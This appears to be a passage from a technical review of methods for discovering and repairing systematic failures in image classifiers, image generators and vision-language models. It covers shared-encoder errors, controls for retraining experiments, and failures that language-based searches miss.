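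Tong and colleagues ran MultiMon again with T5 in place of CLIP. GPT-4 named eight patterns, and on average 77.3% of the new pairs written from them collided. The team reports that two of the patterns don't occur in CLIP: confusing "he" with "they", and confusing times of day such as sunrise and midnight. DeepFloyd, which uses T5, drew wrong pictures for prompts such as "they are changing tires", and the paper shows examples of prompts that T5 failed on but Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP, got right.

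These examples are the study's best evidence that a shared encoder causes shared errors, because the failures changed when the encoder did. But the team chose them by hand and gives no rates, and the two generators differ in more than their text encoders.

The evidence from other types of system is even weaker. A video generator showed a turning turbine when prompted with "a wind turbine at rest", and a 3D scene generator put eight chairs around a table instead of four. The team selected one wrong output for each example, so we can't tell how often these systems fail.

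### Shared parts, shared data or hard inputs

Models may fail alike because they share a component, because they learned from similar data, or because the inputs are hard for any system.

Models without a known common component still share many errors. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 17,056 questions about photographs. A question counted as missed only if the model got it wrong all three times it was asked. For each pair of models, both missed 32% to 37% of the questions that at least one missed. If two models each independently missed 15% of questions, this overlap would be only 8%.

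When two models missed the same question, GPT-5 assigned both errors to the same one of 12 types 71% to 76% of the time. GPT-5 was given the question each time, so it may have been partly classifying the questions rather than the errors. Stronger evidence comes from a small predictor that estimated which questions each model would miss, with an AUC of about 0.8, without using any of that model's answers. Something about the inputs makes these errors likely, though the cause could be a gap in the models' similar training data or even a wrong answer key.

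Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that a question was about and measured how much the answers of six models shifted. The rank correlation of these shifts between two models averaged 0.51 within a family and 0.37 across families. Models in the same family were therefore more similar, but most of the similarity remained across families. Some of that similarity may come from the test itself, because one program chose where to blur for all six models.

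A model can ignore the blur and still answer correctly. Zhang also ran Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model with its own image encoder, on MMVP, the 2024 benchmark built from pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically. The model got most questions right. It got 15% wrong in the fifth of questions where blurring affected it least and 25% wrong in the fifth where blurring affected it most, while guessing would get about 50% wrong.

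Even when models share an image encoder, the encoder may not cause their errors. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, looked inside LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for evidence of the correct colour, material or shape. They estimate that this evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Using their cautious lower bounds for these shares, missing visual information explains at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39.0% of Qwen's. An encoder could still contribute by storing information in a form that the language model cannot easily use. Gideoni and colleagues found fewer failures in models whose image encoders were better aligned with language.

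They also identified a way that training data could cause shared failures. A vision-language model could fail to recognise a concept that its image encoder and language model had both learned, if the data used to connect the two omitted that concept. Two models built from entirely different parts could therefore fail alike if the same concept was missing from the data used to connect their parts.

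Models may share a failure because the input is hard for everyone, and human performance helps to rule this out. All nine models missed the same 73 removed parts in MissingBench-Verified. Human annotators would have been right about 85% of the time on those parts even if all their errors on the edited pictures had fallen there.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
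| Shared component | The encoder, with the same training data | The failures change with the encoder |
| Shared training data | The data, with the same design | The failures change with the data |
| Hard inputs | Unrelated models and people | All of them do badly |
| Wrong answer key | People who haven't seen the key | They agree with the models |

Researchers could test how much the text encoder contributes to the failures MultiMon finds by training the same image generator twice, once with CLIP and once with T5. Before generating any images, they would choose some sentence pairs that only CLIP encodes almost identically and some that only T5 does, then give all the pairs to both versions. Suppose each version fails on 60% of its own encoder's pairs and 30% of the other encoder's. The encoder would then account for 30 percentage points of that 60%. The other 30 points, which occur with either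 encoder, would need one of the other explanations.

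## Retraining models on the failures found

Retraining a model on examples of a reported failure can also test whether the report was right. Suppose the report is that a detector misses stop signs in snow. If training on a few images of snowy signs helps the detector find them in new photographs and changes little else about its behavior, then the report described a real weakness.

Improvement alone proves little, because extra training data of almost any kind can help. A fairer test retrains two copies of the model, one on examples of the failure and one on the same number of ordinary pictures, and compares them on new examples of the failure:

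specific gain = accuracy after targeted training − accuracy after ordinary training

Even a large specific gain doesn't show that the description identifies the cause. In the chest X-ray experiment where the planted weakness affected frontal views, training on X-rays from portable machines would probably have helped, because most of those are frontal.

### Repairing an ImageNet classifier with 600 photographs

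Gao and colleagues took 30 failures, such as lemons next to tea, that people had found with AdaVision in six ImageNet classes. They trained one copy of the classifier ViT-H/14 on 20 photographs of each failure, 600 in all, and another copy on 600 photographs retrieved with plain descriptions of the same six classes. The appendix describes a short training run of five steps with 16 photographs each, which would cover only 80 of the 600 unless "steps" means passes through the whole set.

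| Test pictures | Before | After ordinary pictures | After failure pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 failures, new photographs from LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The 30 failures, photographs from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 12 other failures in the same classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| 19 control topics with other correct answers | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| The six classes in five shifted test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
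| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The shifted test sets contain unusual versions of ImageNet's classes, such as sketches. The control topics test whether the classifier has just learned to predict "lemon" more often. For example, one control topic was consommé, because the classifier had often mistaken lemon tea for it. Accuracy did not fall on the control topics or on ImageNet as a whole.

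Accuracy on the 30 failures rose by 18.6 points, but retraining on ordinary pictures accounted for 9.9 of those points, leaving a gain of 8.7 points from retraining on the failures. The corresponding gain on the Google photographs was 7.7 points, so the classifier had not just adapted to the look of LAION-5B's pictures.

Training on the failure pictures also beat training on the ordinary ones by 9.1 points on the 12 other failures, which were unrelated to the 30 descriptions (one was curling brooms on ice). The repair was more specific when measured by the errors left after ordinary training. Training on the failure pictures removed half of those errors on the 30 failures and about a quarter on the other 12. Some of the benefit probably came from training on hard pictures in general, since ViT-H/14 already recognised nearly all the ordinary ones. A third copy, trained on 600 misclassified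 pictures that fit none of the 30 descriptions, would separate this effect from that of training on the described failures.

### Choosing and rebalancing real data

HiBug2 describes weak slices by combinations of tags and repairs a model by picking new training pictures that match its worst slices. When Chen and colleagues added 500 of these pictures to ResNet-18's training data, its accuracy on a separate test set rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random pictures instead raised it to 81.7%. Targeting mattered more for an object detector, whose average precision rose from 0.651 to 0.683 with HiBug2's pictures but only to 0.655 with random ones. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether the models improved on their weak slices.

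A smaller experiment used a single slice, sitting white teddy bears. After training on 20 matching pictures, ResNet-18's accuracy on the slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 84.0% to 86.2%, on weak slices that shared a tag with this one, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on weak slices that shared none. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting. Twenty passes over only teddy bears may also have made the classifier more likely to predict "teddy bear", which would raise accuracy on the slice even if whiteness and posture had nothing to do with the errors. Training on 20 random teddy bear pictures would test this.

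LADDER, which has a language model propose the attributes a classifier depends on, retrains the classifier without new pictures. For each proposed attribute, such as a chest drain, it uses an encoder's similarity scores to label held-out pictures as having the attribute or not. It then retrains only the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of these pictures, in which the attribute no longer predicts the class. This gives a separate last layer for each attribute, and LADDER classifies each new picture with the layer whose attribute matches it best.

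Ghosh and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier is least accurate. DFR, one of their baselines, also retrains the last layer on balanced data but requires the true attribute labels.

| Task | No repair | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | 69.1% | 88.2% | 91.4% |
| Blond hair | 62.2% | 87.1% | 88.9% |
| Collapsed lung | 60.3% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
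| Breast cancer | 69.8% | 71.2% | 76.4% |
| Abnormal mammogram | 45.6% | 68.1% | 82.5% |

DFR is a fairer comparison than the unrepaired classifier, which never trained on the held-out pictures. LADDER beats DFR by 1.8 to 14.4 points (the paper gives the largest gap as a relative improvement of 21.1%). On blond hair, another baseline, GroupDRO, reached 88.1%, less than a point behind LADDER. Ghosh and colleagues applied the same repair to the groups found by Domino and Facts, and it worked less well. Since only the groups differed, this is good evidence for LADDER's descriptions.

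For the medical tasks, the worst group contains only patients who have the condition, such as those with a collapsed lung and no drain. A classifier that diagnosed a collapsed lung in everyone would score 100% on this group. Worst-group accuracy therefore needs a second measure alongside it, either one that counts false alarms or one that doesn't improve when a classifier simply diagnoses the condition more often, such as the AUC that Ghosh and colleagues also report.

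### Repairing classifiers with edited pictures

If a failure is rare, there may not be enough photographs to train on. In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made more photographs for classifiers that tell whether a person is wearing lipstick. They edited training photographs, for example by changing a person's hair colour, and kept the original label. They used a vision-language model to reject edits that had gone wrong.

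SafeFix included a control for rarity. For a classifier built on CLIP's design, red and yellow hair were both rare in the data, but only yellow hair caused many errors. Adding pictures of yellow-haired people raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding pictures of red-haired people lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.81 points. This suggests that rarity alone did not determine which pictures helped. However, the red-haired pictures gave comparable gains on some other attributes and overall, so the benefit was not entirely specific to the yellow-haired pictures.

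The team also searched for failures again after the repair. The number of rare failures in a ResNet-18 fell from 10 to 4 on the lipstick task and from 13 to 7 on a set of 10 ImageNet classes. But they used the same validation photographs to find the failures and to evaluate the repair, so a group that looked weak partly by chance would tend to look better after any retraining. The groups were also small. Accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90% to 74.76%, which is consistent with five more correct pictures out of 103.

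### Repairing vision-language models with generated pictures

For vision-language models, a repair has to supply questions and answers as well as pictures. Three recent studies do this in different ways:

- AuditDM, the tool that Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Differences That Matter*, describe, trains a model to write questions and picture prompts on which the target model disagrees with a group of other models. The group's shared answer becomes the training answer.
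- Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, had GPT-4o explain the mistakes of LLaVA-1.5-7B and write similar examples, some with generated pictures.
- Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *VisionFoundry*, generated 10,000 pictures for ten skills, such as judging depth. They took these weaknesses from earlier benchmarks instead of searching for new ones.

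The table gives some of their results on photographs that were not part of the training data.

| Study | Repaired model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | PaliGemma2-3B | GQA | 68.1% | 71.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma3-4B | RealWorldQA | 54.5% | 61.4% |
| Ben Melech Stan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OK-VQA | 57.0% | 61.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | RealWorldQA | 65.0% | 66.9% |
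| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMVP, pairs | 35.3% | 42.0% |

The main results of all three studies come from existing benchmarks, with no matching test on new generated pictures, so we can't tell how much of what the models learned from generated pictures failed to carry over to real ones. That loss can be large, as it was for the classifiers that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on pictures from newer generators.

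Generated pictures may not account for most of the improvement, either. In separate tests of AuditDM's parts on PaliGemma2-3B at a lower resolution, new questions about existing photographs raised the GQA score by 2.3 points, edited pictures by 1.0 and fully generated ones by 0.7. Fully generated pictures made the model worse at answering questions about diagrams.

The studies differ in whether they control for the amount of training data. In AuditDM's main comparison for PaliGemma2, the unrepaired model gets no extra data, so any improvement could come from targeting the model's failures or just from training on more examples. Zhou and colleagues compared training on 4,000 ordinary examples with training on a mixture of 2,000 ordinary and 2,000 generated ones, and the mixture led to better results on tests of visual perception.

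Ben Melech Stan and colleagues generated 9,009 training examples from 607 of LLaVA's failures on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge. Adding the same number of real OK-VQA examples instead lowered the score to 54.3%, but this is a weak control because LLaVA-1.5's standard training data already included OK-VQA questions, which the real examples probably repeated. A better comparison used 62,461 examples from each of several sources. The failure-based data gave an OK-VQA score of 60.8%, while three untargeted datasets gave scores of 50.4% to 55.8%. The failure-based data never came first on five other benchmarks that none of the failures came from, as we would expect if its benefit was specific to the failures it targeted.

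The gain also depended on the strength of the teacher, the model that explained LLaVA's mistakes and wrote the new examples. When Qwen2-VL-7B replaced GPT-4o in this role, the OK-VQA result fell by 6.5%, enough to cancel most or all of the gain. The repair therefore needed good new examples as well as knowledge of where LLaVA failed.

### Gains that come from the form of the answer

Some gains are probably too large to come from better vision alone. After training on VisionFoundry's pictures, MiMo-VL-7B's score on MMBench, a general test, rose from 50.5% to 81.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to better perception, but the training examples also taught the model to give short answers, which are easier for a program to grade. Similarly, LLaVA's accuracy at choosing between two kinds of pet rose from 39.6% to 96.4% after training on generated examples. Guessing would score about 50%, so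 the original model was probably failing at something other than telling the animals apart.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes such a case in a text-only language model. The model reached the right answer but kept writing, so the grading program rejected the result. A mistake in the training setup had prevented the model from learning when to end an answer. Adding training examples of the supposedly weak skill would not have addressed this cause.

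### Controls for a repair study

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount of ordinary data | Any extra data would have helped | 600 plain photographs for ViT-H/14 |
| The same amount of data on a harmless attribute | Any unusual data would have helped | Red hair in SafeFix |
| New examples from another source | The model learned the look of one collection | Google photographs for ViT-H/14 |
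| Similar pictures with a different correct answer | The model gives the repaired answer too often | Consommé without lemon |
| A new search after the repair | The repair caused failures elsewhere | The recount in SafeFix |

Finding a failure, training the model and grading the repair should each use a separate set of pictures. The retrained model and the one it is compared with should also get the same amount of training, because a model can improve just by training longer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* changed only the training examples, keeping the training recipe and amount of text fixed. Given 128 attempts at each of 30 mathematics contest problems, the model solved eight at least once, up from two.

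Researchers need to check retrained models for new failures on more than the benchmarks that show the gain. VisionFoundry's training lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores on several general tests by about a point, which perception tests alone would not have shown. Hashmi and colleagues warn that short-answer benchmarks also miss faults in behaviour. Their own failure search found unwarranted refusals and gibberish arithmetic without a starting hypothesis for either.

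### Why a repaired encoder does not repair existing systems

If many systems share an encoder that confuses left with right, it is tempting to fix the encoder once. But a vision-language model usually consists of an encoder E, a connecting network P and a language model L, so that its answer to a picture x is

answer = L(P(E(x)))

Each system has its own copy of E, which does not change when someone releases a repaired version, E′. Replacing E with E′ in an existing system may make the system worse, because P was trained on the vectors that E produced. For example, if E′ produced the same vectors as E but with the same rotation applied to all of them, the cosine similarity between any two pictures would be unchanged. E′ would then do as well as E on tests of similarity, but P would receive vectors it had not been trained to process.

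Developers could train E′ to produce nearly the same vectors as E for ordinary pictures, and to differ only for pictures that E had failed to distinguish. P could then still interpret most pictures. But P was trained on vectors that were almost the same for a dog facing left and a dog facing right, so it probably did not learn to interpret the new difference. The developers would still need to retrain P, and perhaps L, and then test the whole system again.

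The repair may not improve the encoder outputs that a system uses. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's patch vectors, so a change that improved only the summary vector would not affect it. Tools that search stored vectors would also need their pictures encoded again before they could use the repaired encoder. AdaVision, for example, compares its queries with stored CLIP vectors for five billion pictures.

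## Failures that a search through language misses

Developers usually need a description of a failure so that they can collect or generate matching pictures and retrain the model on them. But some errors have a regular cause that no search tool has described.

### How a failure gets lost

ResNet-50 classified one of the crayfish images that Wiles and colleagues generated as a chain-link fence. They write that a person can see the reason at once. The captioner described an orange, very detailed crayfish with two antennae, facing the camera, but left out whatever made the image look like a fence. This was probably some kind of mesh, since the same search linked such errors to nets.

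This caption includes nothing that would lead a generator to draw a mesh. Wiles and colleagues report no failure rate for the caption, but without the mesh the rate should be close to that for ordinary crayfish, about one such error in 200,000. The program would then drop the caption as a failed hypothesis, even though the original error had a clear cause.

The search can still find such a failure if another picture's caption mentions the cause. The search started from 20 pictures of crayfish that ResNet-50 had classified as fences, and at least one of their captions evidently mentioned a net. If one caption in ten mentions the cause, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will. More pictures won't help if the captioner never mentions causes of that kind.

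Captioning models learn mostly from captions that people wrote, and people leave a lot out. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) had people caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With COCO's ordinary instructions, 23 captions included a count of objects, eight described a position and two mentioned something absent. When the instructions asked for these details, the figures rose to 39, 14 and 52. Requiring longer captions only added more of the kinds of detail people already tended to mention.

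A search that relies on a language model to propose failures can miss one even earlier, if the model never proposes it. When Tong and colleagues gave GPT-4 no example pairs, it missed most of the failure patterns that MultiMon had found.

Some failures have no natural description. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) found that some ordinary noise samples lead to distorted pictures, and that neighbouring samples lead to similar distortions. A search that varies only the wording of prompts can't find these failures, because the noise causes them.

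A search can miss a well-described failure if the encoder retrieves the wrong photographs or the generator draws what the prompt ruled out. The steps probably miss some of the same failures, because captioners, encoders and generators all learned from similar captions. If five steps each independently missed a fifth of all failures, one search would find only about a third of them, but repeated searches would find many of the others. If all five steps missed the same fifth, one search would find 80%, but repeated searches would never find the rest.

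### Using CLIP to find what CLIP misses

Suppose a classifier fails on 40% of dogs without a collar and 10% of dogs with one, and half the dogs wear collars. To discover this, a tool has to sort the photographs. If CLIP puts each photograph in the correct group with probability a, then

measured gap = (2a − 1) × true gap

The true gap is 30 percentage points. The tool measures a gap of 24 points when *a* is 90% and no gap when *a* is 50%. When *a* is 20%, it measures an 18-point gap in the wrong direction and reports that collars cause the errors.

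The last case is a real risk, because CLIP often responds to the noun and ignores the "no". In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) had CLIP choose the correct description of a picture from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct option named something as present, but only 3% when it named something as absent, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger encoders did no better on the test as a whole.

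CLIP handles numbers better than negation. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, one version of CLIP scored 12.3% on negation, where guessing would score 25%, and 64.1% on counting, where guessing would score 11.1%. The counting result may be too favourable, because the photographs came from the data used to train that version. *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning* (2025) also found that CLIP made more errors as the number of objects in a picture grew. A search that uses CLIP to sort pictures by number will therefore make a real difference look smaller, and a search that sorts them by what is missing may reverse the difference.

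The missing detail may still be in CLIP's vectors. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested pictures of two objects with different attributes, such as an orange square and a blue triangle. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the attributes swapped 50% to 56% of the time, about as often as guessing. But a linear classifier trained on the picture vectors identified the attribute of a given object at least 95% of the time. Grouping pictures by their vectors can therefore separate cases that a written query can't, although the study did not test negation or position.

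The table shows what this means for a failure that depends on something being absent.

| Tool | What the shared encoder does | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | Groups pictures, then picks a phrase for each group | May find the group but give it the wrong name |
| AdaVision | Retrieves photographs for a written topic | May retrieve the wrong photographs until the user has marked some failures |
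| LADDER | Finds sentences about what correctly classified pictures have and the others lack | Partly avoids the problem, because the missing thing is present in the correct pictures |
| MultiMon | Is itself the model under test | The confusion is what the tool is looking for |
| HiBug2 and GH-ESD | Nothing, because a vision-language model describes the pictures | Avoid CLIP's mistakes but not those of the vision-language model |
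| Revelio | Nothing, because the program records what it put in each scene | Avoids the problem |

CLIP may be adjustable without retraining. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a direction in CLIP's vector space that corresponds to negation, and shifting a query along it improved CLIP's handling of negation. The vision-language models behind HiBug2 and GH-ESD also have trouble with absence, as did the models tested on MissingBench-Verified.

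Encoder mistakes can also make a search report false failures. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025), a search that relied on CLIP's labels ranked pale skin as the worst slice. A version that checked label quality rejected this slice as invalid.

### Searches that start from pictures

Starting from the errors themselves avoids the need for a caption. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, took validation pictures of one class and trained a linear classifier to predict which ones the target model had got right:

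h(x) = w · E(x) + b

E(x) is CLIP's vector for picture x, and the vector w and the number b are learned. A negative h means the target model will probably get the picture wrong, so w points from hard pictures to easy ones in CLIP's space.

One test of the method used a model that judged whether faces were old or young. Old women and young men were rare in the model's training data, and it often misjudged their age. These two groups made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the pictures that the method flagged as likely errors. The flagged pictures came from these groups more consistently than those flagged by Domino, another method.

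The direction can also replace the caption when generating new pictures. Jain and colleagues took CLIP's vector for "a photo of a cat", moved it towards the hard end and gave it to a generator that accepts CLIP vectors. The generator drew white cats on grass. Across all the classes they tested, the target model did worse on the hard pictures than on ordinary generated ones. In principle, this method could preserve a cause of failure that a caption leaves out, such as the crayfish's mesh, if CLIP's vectors capture it and the generator can draw it.

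The method also suggested a weakness in a classifier that looked for fluid around the lungs. Among X-rays without the condition, the flagged ones looked blurrier and darker than the rest. According to the records, 60% of the flagged X-rays were AP X-rays, in which the beam enters from the front, compared with 38% of all X-rays in the class. Doctors often use this position for patients who are too ill to stand. The published figures imply an error rate of about 18% on these X-rays and 9% on the others.

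However, AP X-rays also made up 55% of the classifier's actual errors, so anyone who compared the errors with the records would have seen much the same pattern. The method mainly helped by picking out typical examples, which gave the researchers a visible clue. They did not run a word-based search on the same X-rays, so we can't tell whether it would have missed this weakness.

The method can work without CLIP. Vectors from Inception, a network trained only on labelled pictures, worked almost as well on the faces, but they can't be matched with text to suggest a name. The target model's own vectors added little to its confidence scores. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* also groups errors without captions, but by default it uses CLIP's picture vectors, which depend on what CLIP learned from captions.

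Konforti and colleagues compared several approaches directly. The table gives each approach's precision@10, the measure used to test Domino, on classifiers that predict named concepts before choosing a class. GEORGE groups images by the target model's own vectors, and CB-SLICE groups errors by the concepts the target model predicted.

| Task | Domino (CLIP vectors) | GEORGE (target's own vectors) | HiBug2 (words first) | CB-SLICE (predicted concepts) |
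|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Male and female faces | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Sum of two digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Domino, which uses words only at the end to describe the groups it has found, beat HiBug2 on three of the four tasks. CB-SLICE did best overall, but the concept labels used to train its classifiers included attributes that defined the weak groups, such as the background behind a bird. CB-SLICE therefore depends on words too, and someone has to supply the labels and train a special classifier.

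All the weak groups in this comparison have names, because researchers had to label them to score the tools. The table can't show how well any tool finds a failure that nobody knows how to describe.

CB-SLICE also found a failure that was not on the list. The classifier often misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so it gave a total of 5 instead of 6. Konforti and colleagues suggest that the model mistakes certain ways of writing a 3 for a 2. The description of the failure doesn't specify which ways, so a developer would still have to study the pictures to identify them.

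*FailSAE* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to find features inside a vision-language model, then uses those features to predict whether the model will fail. The features are closer to the model's own processing than an outside caption is, but people still have to work out what each one represents.

### One description, several causes

A description can accurately identify where a model fails without explaining why. "Land birds on water" is a standard example of a weak slice, yet Konforti and colleagues' classifier got about 80% of these pictures right. In one group of errors, it had also mistaken the birds for medium-sized ones. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so the errors came from the mistaken size and the background together.

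A vision-language model may recognise what an image shows and still answer wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, studied questions such as where a photographed insect is native to. One model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave the wrong continent. In another case, a model mistook Mukden Palace in Shenyang for the Forbidden City and placed it in Beijing. A search might describe both errors as "wrong about where things come from", which would hide that only the second was a failure of recognition.

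Vo and colleagues separated such cases with follow-up questions. They first asked the model whether the picture showed the correct subject, then asked about three wrong alternatives. A model that answered any of these incorrectly had failed to recognise the subject. If it recognised the subject but had got the original question wrong, they asked that question again with the subject's name included. A correct answer meant that the model had the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer suggested that it lacked the fact.

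They tested four open models, including Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on two sets of questions.

| Result | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognised it, answered only when given the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised it, wrong even when given the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

These are shares of all the questions, including those the models got right. Better pictures of moths would do little to help a model that recognises the moth but has never learned where it lives.

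The team also degraded some pictures until the models no longer recognised the subject, then tried to predict the cause of each failure and apply a suitable remedy. GPT-5 repaired the picture, identified the subject, reworded the question or supplied facts. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, but supplying facts accounted for the largest part of the gain in most settings, so the overall gain doesn't show how much choosing the right remedy helped.

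The labels are approximate, because a model that guessed independently on all four recognition questions would pass one time in 16, and a model might recognise a moth too vaguely to recall facts about that species. Predictions of whether a model lacked a fact or failed to retrieve it were barely better than chance, with an average score of 53.5 compared with 49.8 for random guessing.

### Why words are still useful

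Chen and colleagues call interpretability a key requirement for finding groups of errors, because the results have to be useful in practice. A developer can ask a photographer for stop signs in snow, but not for pictures with a negative h. Another team can also test the same description with different photographs and a different encoder. They couldn't do this with w, which only has meaning in the vector space where the program learned it.

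A description also lets people judge whether a failure matters and notice when the explanation is wrong. Participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses, so the researchers could test them and reject many.

Researchers can repair some failures without describing them in words. Jain and colleagues retrained their face classifier with extra weight on the training pictures that their method flagged. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.0% on young men and from 54.2% to 56.8% on old women. Using the true labels to give extra weight to everyone in those two groups produced 60.0% and 56.9%. However, they used captions to make new training pictures of cats, dogs and other objects.

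Developers could use both approaches by setting aside the errors that fit a confirmed description, then training a linear classifier to tell the remaining errors from correctly classified pictures. If the classifier predicts errors better than chance on new pictures, there is still a pattern that no description covers. This check would miss any pattern that the encoder doesn't capture, so it is worth repeating with an encoder that wasn't trained on captions.
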